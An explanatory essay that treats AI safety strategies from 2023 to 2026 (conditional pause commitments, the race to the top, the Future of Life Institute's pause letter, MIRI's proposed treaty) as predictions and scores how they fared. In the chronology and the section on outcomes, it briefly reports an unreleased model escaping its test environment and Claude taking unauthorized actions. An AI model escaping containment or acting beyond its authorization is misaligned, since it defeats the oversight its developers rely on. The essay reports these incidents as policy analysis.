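# How AI safety strategies have fared when their premises were tested

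## What a strategic bet is and how it can be tested

In AI safety, a strategic bet is a plan for reducing the risk from advanced AI that works only if some premise about people, institutions or technology is true. Some people bet, for instance, that AI companies will keep their word, or that governments will step in once the danger is plain. One such bet relied on a promise from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures (Anthropic 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic later called this perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. It dropped the promise in February 2026, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

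Anyone who built a plan on Anthropic's promise to pause was betting that a company under commercial pressure would stop when stopping began to cost money. Anthropic never declared that the time to pause had come, so the bet was never tested.

### How a conditional promise works

Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their early safety promises were voluntary commitments, meaning they were public and no law required the companies to make or keep them.

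Anthropic's promise was also conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. His example is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to ensure that even a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Until it could do these things, the developer should not release the model or even keep it.

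The ability to coach the novice is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a company says it will add protections or stop. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do the dangerous thing. The protections are called safeguards, and they include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and security against theft. A safety framework is the published policy in which a company ties its thresholds to its safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first versions used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which grow stricter as models become more capable, a scheme borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

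Evaluation is the hardest part to get right. The ideal test would give one group of novices the AI model, give a control group only textbooks and search engines, ask both to produce and release a real weapon, and compare their success. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers mostly set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A low score on an easy task is decent evidence that the model would make a poor weapons adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it would make a good one. This had become a practical problem by February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced its rewritten policy. It reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle this, and the results were ambiguous.

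### From a strategy to a prediction

The claim "Companies will pause if tests show danger" is too vague to test, because almost any course of events would fit it. To make it testable, one has to specify who will act, what they will do, under what condition, and by when.

A test of the idea that companies will stop must first specify which companies it covers, because they did not all promise the same thing. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting release and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both kinds of condition, and Cohere had neither. If Cohere released a model despite a bad test result, that would count against the general idea that companies will stop, but Cohere would have broken no promise to halt.

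"Pause" is just as ambiguous. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a hold on the model's release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a hold of at least six weeks on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei had announced three measures: a halt to the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers against misuse improved, limits on the use of one model inside the company, and the postponement of pretraining from November to January. Predictions that Anthropic would pause training therefore need to be scored separately from predictions that it would hold back a release.

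The condition needs the most care. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, it was met only if an evaluation put a model at or near the next safety level and the safeguards for that level were missing. If the safeguards were ready, Anthropic only had to apply them, and training could continue.

Anthropic attached numbers to the first half. One of its warning signs was a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks related to a model copying itself and surviving without human help. It would run its tests every three months and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It designed the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin in effective compute before the level it feared. Suppose the test triggers at an effective compute of 1 and the danger begins at 6. A model that falls just short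 of the trigger at one test can have grown to about 4 by the next. The gap between 4 and 6 gives the testers some time to work while training continues.

If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the test turned out to be too cautious, the company would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. The case of an overcautious test matters when judging the promise, because it allowed a short pause to end with a new test and no new safeguard.

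The remaining question is "by when". A conditional promise usually has no calendar date because its deadline is an event, here the moment a test triggers, so it is easy to wait forever for the promise to come due. Anthropic did give a rough window in 2023, writing that it expected the requirements of the next level, ASL-3, to become relevant "in the next year or two". It switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, twenty months later.

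With all four parts filled in, the loose slogan becomes roughly this: if one of Anthropic's own evaluations, run at the promised intervals, puts a model at or near the next safety level before the required security is ready, Anthropic will stop training that model at once and not resume until the security is ready or further study clears the model. The corresponding sentences for the other companies would differ.

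The condition also has to be fixed beforehand. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that people act as if they had written conditions in 2020, for example that development must pause if an AI shows what looks like deceptive behavior, and then notice that AI models have since met or nearly met them. This is a fair way to show how far standards have drifted, but it is poor evidence about whether anyone keeps promises, because nobody made these promises and a person who picks the conditions after the event can pick ones that have already come true.

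Other conditions are uncheckable because they are beliefs held by a company's own people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development, favors slowing it, and adds that Anthropic believes safe AI is possible and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The statement specifies who would act and what they would do, but an outsider cannot see whether that belief has changed.

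### Five outcomes

A prediction in the four-part form can end in one of five ways.

- *Held*: the condition arose, and the actor did what the prediction named, in time.
- *Partly held*: the condition arose, at least arguably, and the actor did some of it, or did it late, or did it for mixed reasons.
- *Failed*: the condition arose, the deadline passed, and the actor did not do it.
- *Never tested*: the condition has not arisen.
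- *Withdrawn before the test*: the actor took the promise back while the condition had still not arisen.

A small case of the first kind comes from Anthropic's public list of safety goals. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) by January 1, 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward program combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic marked the goal complete as of October 6, 2026. The prediction held, though Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

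OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 looks more like the second kind. Its framework committed it to halt further development of a model that reached its "Critical" threshold until it had specified safeguards to match. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two developments as the background to its slowdown: a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. So a test result played a part, but the evidence was provisional and an accident also contributed to the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test result alone would have been enough to cause the slowdown.

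*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company halted some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, after incidents it had disclosed in July. This is evidence for the claim that companies will pause after an accident, but it is weak evidence about whether they will pause on a bad test result alone.

The most common mistake is to read "never tested" as "kept so far". An insurer that has never received a claim has not shown that it pays claims. Similarly, suppose a company has promised to pause training if a certain condition arises. Until the condition arises, the company will continue training whether or not it would keep its promise, so the probability of seeing no pause is 1 either way. Under Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely in both cases should not change anyone's belief about which is true,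 so an observer who began 50 percent sure that the company would keep its promise should still be 50 percent sure.

Sometimes the condition that would trigger a requirement never arises because the company did its work, which counts in the company's favor. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it met the requirement to have protections ready, so the requirement to pause without them never took effect. The two requirements should be scored separately. Anthropic met the first in this instance, which is evidence that the policy changed what the company built, but the second remained untested.

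However, the company itself decides whether the condition has arisen. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic, in arguing for a change to its policy, said it had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. The judgment was also getting harder to make. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but conceded that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. "Never tested" can therefore mean either that no dangerous model appeared or that one appeared and nobody was able or willing to say so.

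The 2023 pause promise belongs in the last category, bets withdrawn before they were tested. Anthropic said it worried that it might have to stop alone while less careful rivals continued, and it wrote in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen". Some people consider "withdrawn" too mild a label. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was more binding.

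This disagreement arises partly because people had different predictions in mind. Nobody can now find out whether Anthropic would have paused under the 2023 terms. But some people's plans depended on the promise still being in place when a dangerous model arrived, so its withdrawal was a loss for them whether or not the company would have paused.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose a company keeps training a model past its threshold without the promised safeguards. The prediction that it would stop has failed, but the strategy rested on several premises: that the tests would detect the danger, that the company would admit the results, that it would be able to stop, and that it would choose to. Better tests may be the remedy if the existing ones missed the danger. But if the company saw the danger and continued anyway, better tests will not help, and supporters of the strategy need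 another source of pressure, such as law.

Anthropic's review of its 2023 policy shows that some premises of a strategy can hold while others fail. Anthropic listed four ways the policy was supposed to reduce risk. First, it would force the company to build safeguards. Second, it would prompt rivals to adopt similar policies, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. Third, crossing a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded others of the danger. Fourth, governments would be ready to help by the time the most demanding safeguards came due. Anthropic judged that the first two had worked. The third mostly had not, because the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade others, and governments had acted slowly.

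Anthropic is assessing its own work here, so the favorable half of the review needs outside support. The dozen frameworks that METR counted give some support for the race to the top, although a rival that publishes a framework has not necessarily changed how it trains or releases models. The unfavorable half is easier to believe because Anthropic had little to gain by admitting it. If the review is right, the plan as a whole did not work as designed, but that does not show that company policies have no effect on rivals. Supporters can make the opposite mistake, because they can always rescue the plan by giving up some minor premise. That is much harder to do if they have said in advance which premise the plan cannot survive without.

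### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter urging a "public and verifiable" pause, quoted in Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*.
- July 21, 2023: Anthropic and other AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- September 19, 2023: Anthropic publishes the first Responsible Scaling Policy, with its promise to pause.
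- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, as METR records.
- May 2025: Anthropic switches on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.
- February 24, 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its policy and drops the pause promise, as Williams and Freund describe.
- August 18, 2026: OpenAI pauses frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escapes its test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.
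- September 1, 2026: Anthropic discloses that it paused some training and hacking tests after its own incidents, Axios reports.
- November 30, 2026: Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, a decision that Amodei calls proactive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

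## The case for working with frontier companies

The case for working with frontier companies starts from the premise that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part. If so, careful people do not stop it by staying out, and they lose their say in how it is built. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic looked for "a middle way".

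Two bets grew out of this premise. The first, the race to the top, is that a careful company competing at the frontier will draw its rivals toward its standards. The second, conditional commitments, is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what to do if a test shows danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combined the two, but either can fail without the other failing.

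### Why safety researchers wanted frontier models

Anthropic made the research argument six months before it published that policy, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gives four reasons for studying the largest models. Some of the worst problems might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge the answer. Researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. And Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who retrain a model or study its inner workings need the model itself.

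In the same document, Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how hard the problem is. If AI turns out to be easy to make safe, Anthropic's existence matters little. If the problem is hard but solvable, the company's job is to find safe ways of training models and spread them. If it is close to unsolvable, the job is to collect proof of that and persuade the world to stop. This last role answers the complaint that the strategy is only a reason to keep building. But it adds the premise that people whose company depends on selling AI would recognize that the problem was close to unsolvable, and Anthropic warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

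### How a good practice is supposed to spread

Research of this kind protects only Anthropic's own models unless others adopt it, which Amodei claims they will. He describes the race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along, not as hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate them because they work quietly and through many separate decisions.

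The simplest way for safety techniques to spread between companies is publication. Once one company has paid to develop a technique and published it, a rival can adopt it cheaply. Anthropic reports that some other companies have built classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons.

Recruitment is the mechanism Amodei describes in most detail. When a candidate joins because Anthropic is known for some responsible practice X, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and a company would want to know why it is losing them. But Amodei gives no example of an X, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second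 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but says candidates may cite X to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The evidence on customers is mixed. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic's safeguards on biology are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. In that case, customers are pulling standards down. Perhaps they will pay for safety that protects them, such as a model that does not leak their data, but resent safety that mainly protects other people.

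Disclosure, by contrast, does not depend on rivals' motives. If a company publishes detailed analyses of the risks from its models, the public and officials can oversee the whole industry better. A frontier company can also lobby for a law with some authority, since it can point out that it already does what the law would require. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

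### The price of leading

Amodei concedes that the race to the top has a drawback. It works better for the leading company, which has more influence on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". According to a footnote, it still works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully.

Amodei put the case for leading more strongly in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Calvin had listed nine things that counted against Anthropic, including its own chip team, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business, and that much of what Calvin criticized followed from the strategy itself, because the race to the top is "hugely more effective" from the frontier. This answer is consistent,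 since a company that has to lead must make the same kinds of purchases as other leading companies. But that also means its purchases can't show whether it is leading carefully.

Better evidence comes from choices that a company interested only in profit would avoid. Amodei offered nine examples, and the clearest is probably the delay of Mythos, a class of models with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic had the first of these models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, as Constantin notes, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So on this one skill the lead lasted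 roughly eight months, and Anthropic used about four of them to get its safeguards ready. The best argument for having a lead is that a company without one would not have had that time.

Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence of what the company will do when it is free to choose.

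The strength of this case depends largely on how much influence a company would lose by coming second. Calvin's list included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that episode better. If the comment were true, the strategy would work for only one careful company, and every other careful company would have to try to overtake it. If Amodei's footnote is right, a careful company could stay slightly behind the leader, speed up the field less, and still do some good by example. Nobody has measured how much influence a company loses by coming second. Mowshowitz thinks the trade is bad because Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety far too low.

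### Agreeing on the response before agreeing on the danger

Conditional commitments were meant for a wider group of people. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the group's earlier name, ARC Evals, makes the case for them both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. Development halts if dangerous abilities appear, as the first audience wants, and otherwise continues, as the second wants.

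An example with invented numbers shows why both might sign. Suppose an immediate pause would lose 100 units of value. A skeptic thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a dangerous model in the next two years, and a worried person thinks the chance is 60 percent. The skeptic will reject an immediate pause, which loses 100 units for certain, but may accept a promise to pause only if a dangerous model appears. By the skeptic's estimate, that promise has an expected loss of 2 units, which may be acceptable for the sake of agreement. The worried person sees a 60 percent chance that the same promise will lead to a pause, which would happen exactly when it is needed.

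The bargain depends on how well the tests detect danger, as METR acknowledged. If they miss half of all dangerous models, the worried person's 60 percent drops to 30. The skeptic, meanwhile, signed because a pause looked unlikely, and if a test does show danger, the skeptic again faces the full loss of 100. Wide support for a conditional promise is therefore weak evidence that the signers will keep it.

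Karnofsky did not think that conditional commitments were the best possible policy. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) at between 10 and 90 percent if people built sufficiently advanced AI soon. He wrote that the world would pause at once if everyone shared his views. But they did not, and he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but leave people free to improve algorithms and stockpile chips, so that progress would be extremely fast when the ban ended. Or the rules might be so loose that only careful people obeyed them.

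He thought a much larger coalition could support conditional pausing. He most valued getting people to agree that the world should prepare for a pause, because they could argue about the exact conditions later. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One commenter replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. If a coalition that large would have supported an immediate pause in 2023, the compromise conceded more than it had to.

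Others at the time thought calls for a pause were too vague. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 essay by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, argues that pause advocates had no coherent policy, whereas a responsible scaling policy was a concrete proposal that companies could adopt right away. Amodei has since given a different reason for rejecting a pause in 2023, which is that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He writes that models were then so weak that studying them to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That may be right about alignment research, but Karnofsky's 2023 essay named another use for the time, building up information security, which could take years.

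### From company policy to law

The strongest version of the case for working with frontier companies relied on voluntary commitments only until the law could take over. METR wrote that it expected such commitments to be insufficient. Karnofsky warned in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

Meanwhile, the policies would give everyone practice. In 2023 nobody knew which tests to run, how often to run them, or which protections should go with which result. Companies could try out answers quickly, and lawmakers could keep the ones that worked. That November, Amodei described such policies as a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). He said that writing one had taken 10 to 20 percent of his time for three months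 and half of a co-founder's. Several teams then had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level's requirements.

Supporters also foresaw that a careful company might stop while careless ones carried on. METR therefore proposed writing an exception into the policy, so that a company could continue past its own limits if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted the other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky suggested a shorter clause, letting a company drop its commitments if an actor who did not follow them was close to building more capable models. METR's version is much more demanding, because it makes the company admit to immediate danger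 when it has most reason to keep quiet.

### The plan in 2024

By 2024 many people in AI safety had joined these ideas into one plan. The LessWrong essay *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes the plan as its author remembers it. The first step was to buy time, mainly through conditional commitments and agreed red lines or, less attractively, through one company getting far enough ahead in the race to have months to spare. The second was to build AI that could double or triple researchers' productivity, and to learn to align or control it well enough to get useful work out of it. The methods could be improvised, as long as they held for models of that strength. The last step was to use all that AI labor to work out how to handle superintelligence, both technically and politically. This step got the least attention, and many people hoped to "wing it".

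The essay gives four premises:

- Nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but there might be enough political will for conditional commitments that allowed pauses once the situation became truly dangerous.
- People had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment by themselves, so they would need AI's help.
- Researchers could get a lot of useful work out of relatively weak AI models, even with methods that would not last.
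- People could specify the technical problems well enough to hand them to AI, even if AI only did well on tasks that are easy to define or check.

The plan was for people to put much of their effort into Anthropic, as a place to do research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a "seat at the table". They would also train people in capability evaluations, develop alignment and control methods for existing models, and do early work on mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings) that AI could later take further. The essay says the community largely did this, though its author now thinks much of it went wrong.

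The author wrote this account very quickly, two years later and after several disappointments, so it may be tidier than what people believed in 2024. Older documents support parts of it. Karnofsky made the argument about political will in 2023, and Anthropic wrote the same year that people would need AI's help to supervise AI. It is less certain whose plan it was. One reader called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research center in Berkeley, and said that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had spent much of its effort making sure people tried other plans too.

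### The bets as predictions

In the four-part form, the two bets and the 2024 plan come to roughly this:

1. Once one frontier company has published a reasonably strong conditional policy, at least one rival will adopt its own within a few months.
2. When a careful company shows that a costly safeguard works, rivals will build something comparable before they release models with the same dangerous ability.
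3. If the safeguards for a dangerous model are not ready, Anthropic will hold back the release until they are, even if this costs it part of its lead.
4. If a model crosses a company's threshold and the required safeguards are missing, the company will stop developing or releasing it at once, and will not resume until they are in place.
5. If a company reports that a model has crossed a threshold, other companies and governments will act on the evidence before models of that ability become common.
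6. If a company goes past its own limits because of its rivals, it will first tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe.
7. Once companies' practices have proved workable, lawmakers will make them compulsory, perhaps from late 2026.
8. When AI can double or triple the productivity of researchers, safety researchers will be able to get trustworthy work on alignment out of it, before much more powerful models arrive.

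Only two of the deadlines come from the people who made the bets. METR hoped in September 2023 that more than one developer would have a policy "a few months from now". Karnofsky wrote in September 2024 that rules based on tested commitments were imaginable in "two or so years". The other deadlines are events, chosen because action after them would be too late to help.

The 2024 plan depends most on companies pausing when test results require it, since that was its main way to gain time. Without those pauses, researchers would have to do everything else at the pace of the race, or hope that a careful company had a long lead. The race to the top could still work in that case, because a company that never pauses might improve its rivals' safeguards.

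### What the spread of safety frameworks shows

The prediction that a rival would quickly adopt a policy came true. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic describes both as arriving "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came eight months after its own. By the time of the Paris summit in early 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans, according to Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit*. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks.

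Supporters had also predicted this, so they did not come up with the explanation afterwards. Besides METR's dated statement of hope, City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*, from late October 2023, reports co-founder Jared Kaplan's hope that similar policies "will be embraced by other competitors".

It is harder to say why the rivals did it. Amodei's theory is that a leader's example influences other companies through recruits, customers and the press. But other people were also promoting these policies. METR was already consulting several parties about them in September 2023, and Anthropic credited the group with originating the idea. Karnofsky was privately encouraging companies to adopt them. The British government was advocating them too, as Anthropic noted with approval, and the sixteen companies that signed up in Seoul did so at a summit of governments.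 Even without Anthropic, OpenAI might well have published a framework around the same time. The quick spread is good evidence that people who were worried about AI risk and people who weren't could agree on this kind of policy, as METR and Karnofsky had predicted. It is weaker evidence for the market-like forces in Amodei's theory, because the frameworks would probably have spread without them.

The content of the policies that spread also matters. METR wanted a policy to have five parts: limits on dangerous abilities, protections, evaluations, a readiness to pause, and ways for outsiders to check that the company was doing as it said. The last two constrain a company most, because it can write down the first three without giving up much freedom.

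OpenAI's first framework did have binding rules. Besides the halt to development at the "critical" level, it barred the release of any model that still scored "high" for risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind's was looser. Karnofsky pointed out that it did not match protections to danger levels and left the company to decide case by case. If a model reached a warning threshold too early, Google DeepMind would either put development or release on hold, or continue and "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, to keep any model from reaching the danger level unprotected.

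In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing, and did not make clear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and no company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

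Low scores are not surprising in a field this young, and the study graded what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. The most useful figure for judging the race to the top is 54 percent, the score a company would get if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. At least one company has already committed to each of these practices, so it is hard to call them impossible. Yet the typical company scores only a third as much, and even Anthropic falls 20 points short. If companies were strongly drawn to copy each other's best practices, this gap should be closing. One survey isn't enough to tell whether it is, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

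They also found that several companies judge a model's risk by comparing it with what competitors have already released. Under such a rule, one careless release lowers the standard for every other company, whereas Amodei relies on companies watching each other to raise standards.

A cleaner test of the race to the top would be whether a rival copied an expensive practice that no official had asked for. Anthropic could have provided one in September 2026, when it committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. But in the same essay, Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same, and the White House has since advocated similar measures across the industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Amodei's wider proposal. If their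 companies do admit evaluators on the same terms, it will be hard to tell how much they were influenced by Anthropic's example and how much by government pressure.

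## The case against relying on frontier companies

Amodei expects competition to raise safety standards, but his critics think it mostly lowers them, because a company that holds back loses ground to one that does not. Some critics therefore want governments to halt or slow AI development. Others argue that people who warned about AI helped create the industry, and that its leading companies still profit from the warnings.

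### The 2023 letter

The best-known demand for an outside halt is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on March 22, 2023. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

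Developers and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, lawmakers would set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. Work on making existing models safer could continue.

The institute objected to the race, in which companies were building ever larger models that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. This argument did not depend on GPT-4 being dangerous. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might "at some point" need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and the institute replied that this point had come.

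The premise about companies is clearest in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter. The institute believed that the labs wanted a pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

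Whether a promise is enough depends on how much a company gains by breaking it. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both pause and 1 if both race, while a company that pauses alone gets 0. If racing against a paused rival earns 2 points, each company would rather pause, as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so a public promise might work. If racing alone earns 4 points, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, and only a penalty of more than 1 point will stop it. The institute was assuming something like the first case. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, which suggests the second.

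No company paused, though it is less clear that anyone had predicted a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in a September interview that he had never expected an immediate pause either, and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing one (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*).

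Both men said this afterwards, when it was convenient. The March FAQ is better evidence of what the institute wanted, and it partly supports Tegmark. The institute wrote that its "central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and coordinate, but also that the letter could help channel political will. So changing the debate was a goal from the start, though not the main one.

The letter did well at starting a debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the letter's organizers had lost the fight for a pause but might be winning a longer fight, because voters had begun to tell pollsters about their fears. Tegmark then predicted that if politicians listened to voters instead of lobbyists, they would set safety standards that would force some companies to pause. This prediction is hard to test because the main sign that politicians were listening to voters would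 be the standards themselves.

### MIRI's case for an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to start the field, wants a much longer stop. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its founders set it up in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of aligning AI with human interests. Twenty years later its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the problem in time and made policy and public communication their priorities.

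MIRI was also encouraged by reactions to the subject in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

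MIRI (2024) wrote in its communications strategy that policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone. It expected ordinary bargaining to weaken a proposal until it no longer worked. MIRI therefore ignored advice to moderate its message, arguing that plenty of other groups were already doing that and that a milder warning would not move anyone to take drastic measures. Its fallback request was an "off switch", the legal and technical machinery that would let governments shut down development later if they chose to.

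Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at the labs and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from hoping for "substantial regulatory success" within one to three years. That period is nearly over. The new laws requiring safety frameworks are some progress, but no major power has agreed to the halt that MIRI wants.

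By December 2024, MIRI (2024) was saying that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research together. Nobody can usefully score that forecast, because no one would survive to confirm it, and until then MIRI can always reply that the danger has yet to arrive. MIRI's claims about governments are the ones that events can test.

MIRI has since drafted the treaty it wants governments to sign, beginning with the United States and China (*Summary*, 2026). The treaty would control AI mainly through computer chips, because a handful of companies supply most of the advanced ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

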